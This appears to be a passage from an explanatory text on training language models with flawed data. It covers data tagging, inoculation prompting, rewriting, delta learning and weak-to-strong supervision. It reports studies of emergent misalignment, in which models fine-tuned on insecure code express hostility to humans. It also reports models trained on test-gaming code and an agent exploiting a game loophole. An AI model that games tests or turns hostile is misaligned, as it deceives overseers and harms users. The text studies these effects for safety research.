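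Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on three tasks: avoiding offensive text, avoiding personal information, and following PEP8, the official style guide for Python. Conditional training cut the average offensiveness score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering also worked well and gave the best compliance with PEP8. However, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method on the PEP8 and personal information tasks, as measured by how far the model's predictions differed from a much larger model's.

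Tagging was not always the best method. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems with tests, only filtering matched ordinary training when the models had 100 attempts at each problem. Timing also mattered, as models trained with markers throughout produced less personal information than models trained with them only in the last half or last tenth of training.

A page's web address can serve as a tag that requires no expert scoring, since it gives some indication of the page's likely quality. Gao and colleagues put each document's web domain before the text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) matched a standard model trained on 240 billion.

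The address also let the researchers steer the finished model. On a test of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site in front of the question, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content. Invented addresses helped too. Replacing the addresses in training with meaningless codes worked about as well, which suggests that the main benefit came from grouping documents by source. With the codes, the model had to learn what each group was like from the documents themselves, as in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues with two meaningless tags.

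Quality scores can have a similar effect if they are detailed enough. Fan and colleagues put each FineWeb-Edu document's score before its text. With scores to one decimal place, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without scores. Whole-number scores made no noticeable difference, perhaps because the filter had already removed everything below 3, leaving only three values.

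Tags can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports that models trained with tags became worse at inferring the kind of text from a short passage. A model has to make this inference when a user types one line of code without a tag.

### Emergent misalignment

Mistakes left in training data can do harm beyond teaching the model to repeat them. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by expressing hostility to humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

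*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced the result and extended it to other subjects. The researchers had GPT-4o write correct, obviously incorrect and subtly incorrect answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance, personal finance and several other fields. Fine-tuning on either kind of incorrect answer caused misalignment in every field, and subtle errors caused slightly more than obvious ones. This is a problem for filtering because a filter is most likely to miss subtle errors.

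*Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting traits from LLMs during training can suppress them at test-time* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the model takes the flawed answers as evidence of bad intent, and so becomes more malicious in general. This is supported by the finding that insecure code causes much less misalignment when the user in the training examples asks for it for teaching purposes. But Tan and colleagues also produced misalignment with harmless data about unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which are harder to see as malicious.

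The fine-tuning sets of insecure code and incorrect advice had a far higher concentration of bad examples than ordinary data, in which most programmers who omit the overflow check write otherwise sensible code. A developer who collects examples from one careless source, or fine-tunes on old medical advice, comes closer to the experimental conditions.

### Inoculation prompting

Two groups independently proposed a way to train a model on flawed examples without teaching it the flaw, and both called it *inoculation prompting*. Developers use a prompt to request the unwanted behaviour during training, then remove the prompt before anyone uses the model.

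Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths problems, written in Spanish and capital letters. With ordinary training, the model learned both habits. When each training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals. The proposed explanation is that the instruction already makes Spanish likely, so the use of Spanish adds little training loss and training does little to make the model use Spanish in general.

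In *Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to code that cheats. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model entirely on programs that passed the one visible test by returning a fixed value but failed other tests. With two of the four training prompts that asked for such cheating, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It had apparently learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from these incorrect programs.

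Inoculation is useful when a mistake is so common that filtering it out would leave almost no data, but someone still has to know about the mistake and describe it. Inoculation also doesn't supply the right answer. It mostly preserves the model's earlier behaviour, so a model whose earlier training data usually lacked the overflow check will probably keep omitting it.

The prompt determines which behaviour the method suppresses. Tan and colleagues added the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code data, which removed most of the emergent misalignment, but the model still wrote insecure code without the prompt. Small changes in wording can also matter. To stop a model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, Wichers and colleagues told it in training to *behave* as if the user's solution was correct. This worked, but telling it to *respond* as if the solution was correct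 worked much less well.

Wichers and colleagues found that in four of their five cases, prompts that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to work better in training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the seven-billion-parameter model trained on cheating code, none of the prompts had produced any cheating beforehand, yet some worked very well. This suggests that a prompt may not need to make the behaviour likely before training in order to work.

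According to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), the unwanted behaviour can also return when a prompt shares keywords with the training prompt or says the opposite of it. In the worst case, a user who asks for code without security flaws could get code that has them.

Riché and colleagues propose using a removable set of extra parameters (an *adapter*) instead of a prompt. They first train one adapter on the bad behaviour alone. With that adapter attached and frozen, they train a second on the mixed data, then discard the first. This works even for behaviour that no prompt can produce, and the basic version led to fewer unexpected triggers. In nine experiments, versions of the method gave the best trade-offs on average between suppressing the bad behaviour and keeping the good. But the margins of error were wide, and the versions that kept more of the good behaviour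 also suppressed less of the bad.

### Rewriting

Rewriting keeps the useful parts of a poor example and replaces the rest. Suppose a rewriting model corrects a share r of the bad examples and spoils a share b of the good ones. The share of good examples becomes

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)r

With p = 10%, r = 50% and b = 5%, the share of good examples after rewriting is 54.5%. The first filter in the table reached nearly the same share but threw away 82% of the data. If the rewriting model makes the same mistake, r is zero and the share of good examples can only fall.

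Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, used this approach to make SwallowCode, a 16.1-billion-token Python dataset. They began with about 41 million public code samples and removed those that would not compile, which left 37 million. They then removed samples that scored below 7 out of 10 on pylint, a program that checks code against common standards, which left 24.1 million. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then rewrote each sample twice. The first rewrite followed Google's style guide for Python, with clear names, comments and error handling. The second made each sample run on its own, replaced slow algorithms and turned trivial snippets into useful examples.

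Fujii and colleagues measured each step by further training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 50 billion tokens, 16% of them code, and changing only the code between runs.

| Step | Approximate gain on HumanEval (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Removing broken and low-scoring code | 1–2 |
| Rewriting for style | 7–9 |
| Rewriting for independence and efficiency | 5–6 |

They also tried having the 70-billion-parameter model score each sample and filtering by score. This improved on the pylint filter by less than one point. Rewriting took only 22% more compute than scoring. The finished dataset beat Stack-Edu, a code dataset filtered in much the same way as FineWeb-Edu, by 17.0 points. A similar rewrite of mathematical web pages raised scores by 12.4 points on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, and by 7.6 points on the harder MATH test.

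Correcting mistakes accounts for only part of these gains. The rewriting model was almost nine times the size of the model in training, so the better algorithms it wrote came partly from its own knowledge. The new format may also have suited HumanEval, which asks for short, self-contained functions. The style rewrite lowered scores by about 10 points on MBPP, another set of Python problems. Fujii and colleagues found that the model had learned to choose tidy function names, while the tests called functions by the untidy names in the original problems, so they dropped MBPP from their evaluation.

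They warn that insecure coding patterns may remain in the data and that the rewriting model's preferences may shape the result. A C version of the pipeline would add the overflow check only if its instructions required it or the rewriting model usually included one anyway.

### Estimating skill without labels

Developers sometimes know whose work is good, as when they fine-tune a model on admired authors. More often they have work from many people and no record of who is skilled. Some methods try to infer who is skilled from the data, much as trust functions estimate which of a weak supervisor's labels to trust.

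Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, did this for simulated robots. They assume that every demonstrator mixes the same two kinds of action, optimal and suboptimal, and that a demonstrator's skill is the share of their actions that are optimal. They train a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action. If two demonstrators contribute equally and have skills of 90% and 10%, an optimal action comes from the first 90% of the time and a suboptimal action only 10%, so the actions fall into two distinct groups. The method alternates between sorting the actions and re-estimating each person's skill until the two are consistent.

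When demonstrators' skills are low and similar, the groups are harder to tell apart. If two demonstrators have skills of 15% and 5%, the first produces 75% of the optimal actions and 47% of the suboptimal ones.

In their experiments, Pan and colleagues used six simulated demonstrators with 5,000 actions each. When the demonstrators' skills ranged from 10% to 90%, the estimates of their skill were off by less than half a percentage point. When skills ranged from 5% to 15%, the estimates were off by about 3 to 13 points, often as much as the skills themselves. In the four tasks where the researchers checked individual actions, only 43% to 79% of the actions the method marked as optimal were optimal.

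A second stage repaired most of the damage. The robot practised in the simulator, and the method used these attempts to revise the scores, which raised the share of correct "optimal" labels to between 88% and 99.9%. In the low-skill version of one task, with a four-legged robot, the final reward was 5,932, compared with 1,473 for plain imitation and 5,542 for a standard method trained only on the optimal actions. But the researchers gave the second stage the overall share of optimal actions, which a developer with real data would not know. Practice is also much easier in a simulator than on patients.

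The classifier can separate the actions into two groups, but nothing in the data shows which group is the good one, so the method also needs outside information. Pan and colleagues asked an expert to check five actions, and found that checking just one worked about as well. The classifier can separate the actions only because the demonstrators differ. If every programmer in a collection left out the overflow check equally often, the method could not separate code with the check from code without it.

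## Learning from the difference between weak and weaker examples

A memo that makes its request in the fifth paragraph is poor, and one that makes it in the third is only slightly better. A model that imitated either would make its requests too late. But comparing the two shows that earlier is better, and a model that went further in that direction would put the request first, which neither memo does. Several training methods use comparisons in this way to improve on every example in the data.

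### Ranked demonstrations in robot learning

Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method called T-REX. It starts with recordings of a task, ranked from worst to best. A neural network gives each moment of a recording a reward, and R is the total for the recording. Training pushes the better recording of each pair towards the higher total, using the loss

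−log [exp(R_better) / (exp(R_better) + exp(R_worse))]

A program then practises the task by trial and error to maximise this learned reward. Nothing in this step keeps the program's behaviour close to the demonstrations.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari video games, using 12 recordings of each game made by partly trained programs, with the score hidden. In the best of three training runs, T-REX beat the best recording in seven games. In Breakout, for example, it scored 221, against 32 for the best recording. The exception was Hero, where it scored 0 and the best recording scored 13,235. When online workers ranked pairs of recordings with 63% to 88% accuracy, T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

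A second method, D-REX, needs no human ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, first trained a program to imitate the demonstrator, then made it choose random actions some of the time. More randomness generally meant worse play, so they could rank its attempts by how much randomness they had added. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, although in one game, Q*bert, it did so by using a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

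Pan and colleagues object that in more complex tasks, performance may not fall steadily as noise increases. They add that a fixed learned reward can give the program the wrong signal in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

Adding noise exposes only some kinds of mistake. D-REX treats a feature as irrelevant if it is equally common at every noise level, and as probably good if it is more common without noise. Suppose a driver always brakes too late. Random actions would disrupt this habit, so late braking would be most common in the recordings with the least noise, and the learned reward could favor it.

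### The delta learning hypothesis

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It proposes that a pair of weak answers can improve a model if one is better than the other, even when imitating the better one would not help. The paper calls this difference in quality the *delta*.

In each pair, a small model wrote the *chosen* answer to a prompt and a smaller model from the same family wrote the *rejected* one. Nobody checked which answer was better, but model size was a fairly good guide. Labelling by size matched GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5% of pairs.

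They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on pairs. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) the probability from a frozen copy of the model before training. For a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r, the loss is

−log σ(β[log(π(y_c|x)/π₀(y_c|x)) − log(π(y_r|x)/π₀(y_r|x))])

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. Training can reduce it by making the chosen answer more likely or the rejected one less likely, or even by making both less likely, provided the rejected one falls further. The model therefore does not have to resemble the chosen answer.

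In a simple experiment, Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, wrote an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer before this training. Imitation training on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. DPO that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading, because the model learned from the pairs to add headings but not when to stop. Reversing the preference reduced the average to 1.1, and pairing answers with equal numbers of headings left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

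Geng and colleagues found the same contrast between imitation and preference training on eight standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills. The table gives average scores.

| Model and training answers | Before | Imitating the chosen answers | DPO on the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, answers from weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, answers from weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
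| Llama 3.1 8B, its own answers over a 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

When they reversed the pairs in the last row, the score fell to 63.2, so the gain depended on preferring the better source.

The main experiment trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model, and evaluated it on 11 tests. For comparison, it included the official Tülu 3 preference data, for which much larger models wrote the answers and GPT-4o judged them at a cost of about $10,000.

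| Source of the pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Official Tülu 3 data | Various | 63.0 |

Tülu may have gained from the best pair partly by copying a better model, since Qwen 3B was already slightly better than Tülu on average and scored twice as high on the MATH test. The school word problems in GSM8K give clearer evidence for the hypothesis. Qwen 1.5B scored 66.2 on them and Tülu scored 76.0, yet training on Qwen 1.5B's pairs raised Tülu to 79.8.

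Across 21 pairs of Qwen models, a larger difference in quality generally produced a larger gain, until the difference reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale and the gains levelled off. Two pairs made Tülu worse, both with chosen answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen and rejected answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter version. During training, both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely. Geng and colleagues suggest that when even the rejected answers are much better than the student's own, DPO may train the student out of good behaviour.

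### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple model that answers yes or no according to a weighted sum of its inputs. Let θ* be the correct weights, scaled to length one. For normally distributed inputs, a model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and θ*. A stronger teacher θ_c and a weaker teacher θ_r label each input x with 1 or 0. Training raises the probability of the first teacher's label and lowers that of the second's, which changes the student's weights in proportion to

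(y_c − y_r)x

An input on which the teachers agree therefore has no effect. Averaged over all inputs, the change points along θ_c − θ_r, with both teachers scaled to length one. Each teacher's weights consist of a part along θ* and an error e at right angles to it, so

θ_c − θ_r = (α_c − α_r)θ* + (e_c − e_r)

where α is the cosine of the teacher's angle with θ*. The first term points towards the correct weights whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate, however poor both are. Any error common to both teachers cancels in the second term. The rest of the second term does harm only if it reinforces the student's own error, e₀. Training initially improves the student if

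(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ e₀·(e_c − e_r)

If the teachers' errors point in random directions and the model has many weights, the right-hand side is usually close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs help if the model has more than 2,000 weights. But language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to point in random directions.

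### Later results

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open models, describes using this method to train reasoning models on 200,000 prompts, with chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Further imitation of the larger Qwen's answers made Olmo worse, but DPO on the pairs raised the seven-billion-parameter version's score from 57.6 to 62.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and from 67.8 to 75.1 on LiveCodeBench, a coding test. Its score on the easier MATH test fell from 94.4 to 92.4. These results are evidence that contrasts can help after imitation stops helping. They don't show that a model can surpass both of the models it learns from, because the chosen answers came from a much larger model.

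Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, used only sources weaker than the student. They trained a separate adapter on each of three pairs and then merged the adapters. The merged adapter raised an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 by an average of 6.8 points on reasoning tests, 2.1 points more than the best single pair did.

It is less clear what the student learns from a pair. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics answers sorted by whether the final result was correct. Training it to prefer correct answers to incorrect ones raised its score on mathematics tests from about 71.1% to 73.0%, and training it to prefer one incorrect answer to another raised the score to 71.9%. Even training it to prefer incorrect answers to correct ones produced a gain. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies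 in the quality of the reasoning. The results also mean that a higher test score does not prove that the pairs taught the model which answers were right.

Students can also learn differences unrelated to quality. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) compared data from single pairs of models with data from many models and a judge. For a one-billion-parameter student, the judged data raised the average score by 4.80 points, while the single pairs lowered it by an average of 0.14. In one pair, the larger model's answer was longer 82% of the time. In another, a classifier given only formatting features, such as bold text, could perfectly separate chosen from rejected mathematics answers. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge helped three of four students, but less than the judged data did.

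These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose pairs matched judged data for two students. One possible reason is that some of the new pairs were too strong for the student. In one, a nine-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected answers, which resembles the case that made Tülu worse.

### Iterative label refinement

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) found that DPO helped little when both the demonstrations and the comparisons were unreliable. In most of the experiments, a small model supplied both. A larger model trained to imitate the demonstrations became more accurate than the small model, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation, but it also copied many errors. The larger model then wrote pairs of answers, the small model picked one from each pair as better, and DPO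 trained the larger model on these choices. Several rounds of DPO brought little or no improvement in school mathematics, database queries or safe instruction-following.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to conflicting requirements for β. With a low β, the model learned the small model's mistaken preferences. A high β prevented this, but also prevented the large changes needed to undo the errors learned from imitation. With perfect comparisons, DPO did improve the model, and a low β worked best.

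Their alternative, *iterative label refinement*, uses comparisons to correct the demonstrations. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Train one model on each half.
3. Have each model answer the prompts from the other half, where it has not memorised the mistakes.
4. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
5. Replace demonstrations where the supervisor prefers the new answer, up to 15% of the data, starting with the most confident choices.

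A fresh copy of the original model then trains on the corrected data, so it does not inherit the previous model's errors directly.

Suppose 40 of 100 demonstrations are correct, and the new answers would correct 25 of the wrong ones but introduce errors in 15 of the right ones. A supervisor who picks the correct answer 70% of the time would accept an average of 17.5 corrections and 4.5 errors, leaving 53 correct demonstrations (ignoring the 15% limit). At 20% accuracy, the supervisor would accept an average of 5 corrections and 12 errors, leaving 33.

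The method outperformed DPO in all four combinations of models and tasks, and also in a study where people had one to two minutes to write each demonstration and up to a minute for each comparison. One participant described a "random forest", a machine-learning method, as a forest in nature, and another replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Replacing demonstrations without the comparisons made the model worse.

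DPO's task was much harder here than in delta learning. Geng and colleagues started with a model already trained on good answers, and their pairs came from two models with a known difference in average ability. In this study, the student had just learned from flawed answers and wrote both answers in each pair, so only the unreliable supervisor's choice indicated which was better. Because the studies differ in both respects, they do not show which difference matters more.

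### When both sources make the same mistake

A contrast can correct a mistake only if the better source makes it less often. Suppose the larger model includes the overflow check in a fraction a of its programs and the smaller model in a fraction b. If the two models' programs are independent, the check appears only in the chosen program in a(1 − b) of pairs and only in the rejected program in b(1 − a). The difference is a − b, which is positive only if the larger model includes the check more often.

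| Larger model includes the check | Smaller model includes the check | Only the chosen program has it | Only the rejected program has it | Direction of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 27% | 7% | Towards the check |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 9% | Neither |
| 10% | 30% | 7% | 27% | Away from the check |

In the first row, training favours the check even though both models usually omit it. In the second, the pairs give no information about the check. The third case can happen when larger models copy a common error more faithfully than smaller ones, as the largest GPT-3 did on TruthfulQA.

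A model might still improve in the second row by becoming generally more careful. Lee and colleagues found that training on mathematics pairs also improved results in science and coding, but they did not test mistakes that both sources make. Iterative label refinement has a similar limit. If the demonstrators and the model all omit the check, the supervisor never sees a version that includes it.

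Someone who knows about the mistake can create the missing pairs of better and worse answers. Geng and colleagues suggest damaging good examples or asking people to make small edits to weak ones. A security specialist could take programs that include the overflow check, delete the check, and use the damaged versions as the rejected answers. Editors supply a similar signal for prose when they choose between drafts.

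## Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels

Suppose a trainee labels 10,000 C functions as safe or unsafe and gets 30% of them wrong. A large model that has already learned about integer overflow needs only enough of these labels to identify the task, and it may then classify functions more accurately than the trainee. This is called weak-to-strong generalisation, and it also appeared in the label-refinement experiments.

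### The original experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the effect at OpenAI because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. A small model took the place of the person. For each task, the experiment had four steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels for half of the data. This model is the weak supervisor.
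2. Have the supervisor label the other half, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

The *performance gap recovered* (PGR) compares the three scores:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (model trained on correct labels − supervisor)

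At 0, the student is no better than its supervisor. At 1, or 100%, the supervisor's mistakes have cost the student nothing.

In an image classification experiment, the supervisor scored 56.6%, the student trained on its labels scored 64.2%, and the same student trained on correct labels scored 74.9%. The PGR was (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 41.5%. A less capable student scored 60.7% but had a PGR of about 58%, because it reached only 63.7% with correct labels. A higher PGR therefore doesn't always mean a better model.

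The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language tasks, including science questions and ethical judgements, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. Burns and colleagues say in summary that GPT-4 recovered about half the gap with a GPT-2-level supervisor, but they report a median of about 25% for their smallest supervisor and largest student.

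In chess, the student had to find the best first move in a puzzle. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was above 40% for some pairs of similar size but close to zero with the smallest supervisors, and it fell as the student got larger. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before, gave better results than training the largest model directly on the smallest model's labels.

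The third task was reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training the student first to predict the text of the conversations, without the preferences, raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The results on this task are the least encouraging for fields like writing, where the standard is a human preference.

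A student that fitted unlimited labels perfectly would copy its supervisor and have a PGR of zero. These students trained on limited data for a few passes at most, and the larger ones agreed less often with the supervisor's mistakes, though the students still learned some of those mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by 15 points, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

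### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues reduced this copying with an extra term in the training loss, which rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. Let f be the probability that the student gives to "yes" and w the probability that the supervisor gives to it. Let h be 1 if f is above a threshold and 0 if it isn't. With CE for cross-entropy, the loss is

(1 − α) × CE(f, w) + α × CE(f, h)

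This is the same as training the student towards a target of (1 − α)w + αh, where w is the supervisor's probability and h is the student's own prediction, rounded to 0% or 100% by a threshold. Suppose the question is whether a function needs an overflow check. The supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 20% and the student gives it 90%, which is above the threshold, so h is 100%. Training on the supervisor's label alone would pull the student towards 20%. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 100% = 80%, so the student keeps answering "yes".

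For the largest students, α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor's labels shaped the student's answers at the start. Once α passed 0.5, the target for each example always favored the student's own answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on the language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%.

For smaller students, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training. It also depends on knowing roughly what share of answers should be "yes". Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that half of each batch was above it, which suited their balanced data, and they saw poor results with confidence losses on very unbalanced data. If 3% of functions lacked a necessary check, a threshold that marked half of all functions as faulty would train the student to raise many false alarms. If the student already predicts that the check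 is unnecessary, the loss makes it more confident in that prediction.

Other methods also let the student rely on its own knowledge or weigh its supervisors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) describes a classifier trained to predict which questions the student can already answer. The student's labels are used for those questions and the supervisor's for the rest. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a student that takes labels from several supervisors and adjusts the weight of each during training. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, although it had no information about how accurate each one was.

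A simpler approach is to keep only the labels the supervisor is most confident in. Burns and colleagues found that this helped when about 60% of all labels were correct but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that filtering can also lower the quality of the remaining questions and leave the student weak on hard problems. The paper's two-stage method, which improves both labels and questions, reached a PGR of up to 100% with some models on mathematics.

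### Trust functions

A supervisor's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its labels are right, partly because models are often confident when wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, instead use the supervisor's *hidden states*, the numbers a model computes in its internal layers before it produces an answer. Hidden states can indicate whether the answer is right even when the output does not.

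The supervisor, or teacher, first answers questions from a dataset with known answers. A small neural network, the trust function, learns to predict whether each answer is correct, using the hidden state from the teacher's last layer at the end of that answer. The teacher then labels new questions without known answers, the trust function scores each label from 0 to 1, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

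In the main experiment, the researchers trained the trust function on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, then used it to select labels for five other multiple-choice tests, mostly on science. The teacher was the smallest model in each family and scored 43.1% (OLMo2) or 52.6% (Qwen3). The table gives each student's average accuracy, and its training columns compare training sets of equal size.

| Student | Untrained | Random teacher labels | Teacher's most confident labels | Labels chosen by the trust function | Correct labels |
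|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | 43.1 | 49.0 | 49.2 | 50.5 | 49.6 |
| OLMo2 7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52.6 | 59.2 | 59.4 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 69.1 | 74.0 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.0 | 78.5 | 78.8 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

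In five of the eight cases, the trust function's labels and the correct labels gave statistically indistinguishable results. In one case the trust function's labels did significantly better.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report these results as *recovery*, which measures progress from the untrained student's score, whereas PGR measures it from the teacher's. The two measures differ widely for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student.

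| Training | Accuracy | Recovery | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8 | 0% | 81% |
| Random teacher labels | 74.7 | 12% | 83% |
| Labels chosen by the trust function | 80.9 | 96% | 99% |
| Correct labels | 81.2 | 100% | 100% |

By the PGR formula, this student had covered 81% of the gap before it received any labels. Recovery is the stricter measure here, and a recovery figure from this work can't be compared with a PGR from Burns and colleagues.

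The trust function also worked on mathematics, where it helped most outside the Qwen family. A Llama student with eight billion parameters scored 45.8% on a set of MATH problems before training. Its score fell to 43.0% after training on random labels from a one-billion-parameter Gemma teacher, but rose to 51.1% with the trust function, close to the 51.7% it reached with correct labels.

In chess, a Qwen3 student with 14 billion parameters solved 44.1% of puzzles after training on labels that a trust function selected from a teacher that solved only 6.9%. A student trained on correct labels solved 39.9%. Most of that advantage came from the choice of puzzles, since a student trained on the same selected puzzles with correct moves scored 43.6%. Using each student to teach the next larger one raised the final score to 48.2%. The OLMo2 students did less well. The largest scored 41.5% with the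 trust function, compared with 54.5% with correct labels.

The method fails when the format of the task changes. The AUC measures how often a trust function scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The function trained on MMLU averaged 0.92 across the other multiple-choice tests, while one trained on chess puzzles averaged 0.56 on the same tests. So a developer couldn't expect a function trained on exam questions to identify which C programs are safe.

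Even the figure of 0.92 may be too favourable. Trust functions averaged only 0.82 when they were trained on questions from the same test they were evaluated on. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the higher figure mainly to the size of MMLU, which supplied about 100,000 labelled questions. But MMLU's training file also contains questions from other tests, including two of the target tests, ARC and OpenBookQA. With the Qwen3 teacher, the AUC was 0.997 to 1.000 on those and lower on the other two (0.85 and 0.76). Some of the apparent transfer could therefore come from questions that were already in the trust function's training data.

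A user must also decide how many labels to keep. In the multiple-choice experiments, the researchers set this number from the count of labels that the teacher had got right, up to a limit of 2,000, which requires the correct answers. As a practical alternative, they suggest checking a small sample and choosing the lowest trust score for which

r + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) ≤ the acceptable error rate

Here n is the number of checked labels above the score, r is the share of them that are wrong, and δ is the accepted chance that the true error rate exceeds the bound. With 1,000 checked labels and δ = 5%, the square root is about 3.9 points, so a user who wants at most 10% errors can accept at most 6.1% in the sample. The guarantee is looser in practice, because trying many scores makes it more likely that one passes by luck.

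Training the trust function and running this check both require a source of correct answers. If the answer key contained a shared error, the trust function would favour labels with that error, as any filter would.

### Automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic used weak-to-strong training to test whether AI agents could do research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a weak supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The agents had to find ways to raise the PGR on chat preferences. They worked separately but could share findings and code.

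Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000. They did better when each started with a different general direction, because otherwise they soon converged on a few ideas.

One discovered method, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the supervisor as an unreliable witness:

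1. Ask the untrained student which of two answers is better, using several wordings and both orders, and average its preferences.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on comparisons of that kind, using clues such as its confidence and whether it agrees with the student.
3. Combine the student's preference with the supervisor's label by Bayes' rule.
4. Train the student on the combined labels.
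5. Use the trained student's predictions to revise the labels, then train again.

Suppose the student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. On comparisons like this, the supervisor chooses B 70% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The combined probability that A is better is (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 70%. The student therefore still trains towards A despite the label, but with less certainty.

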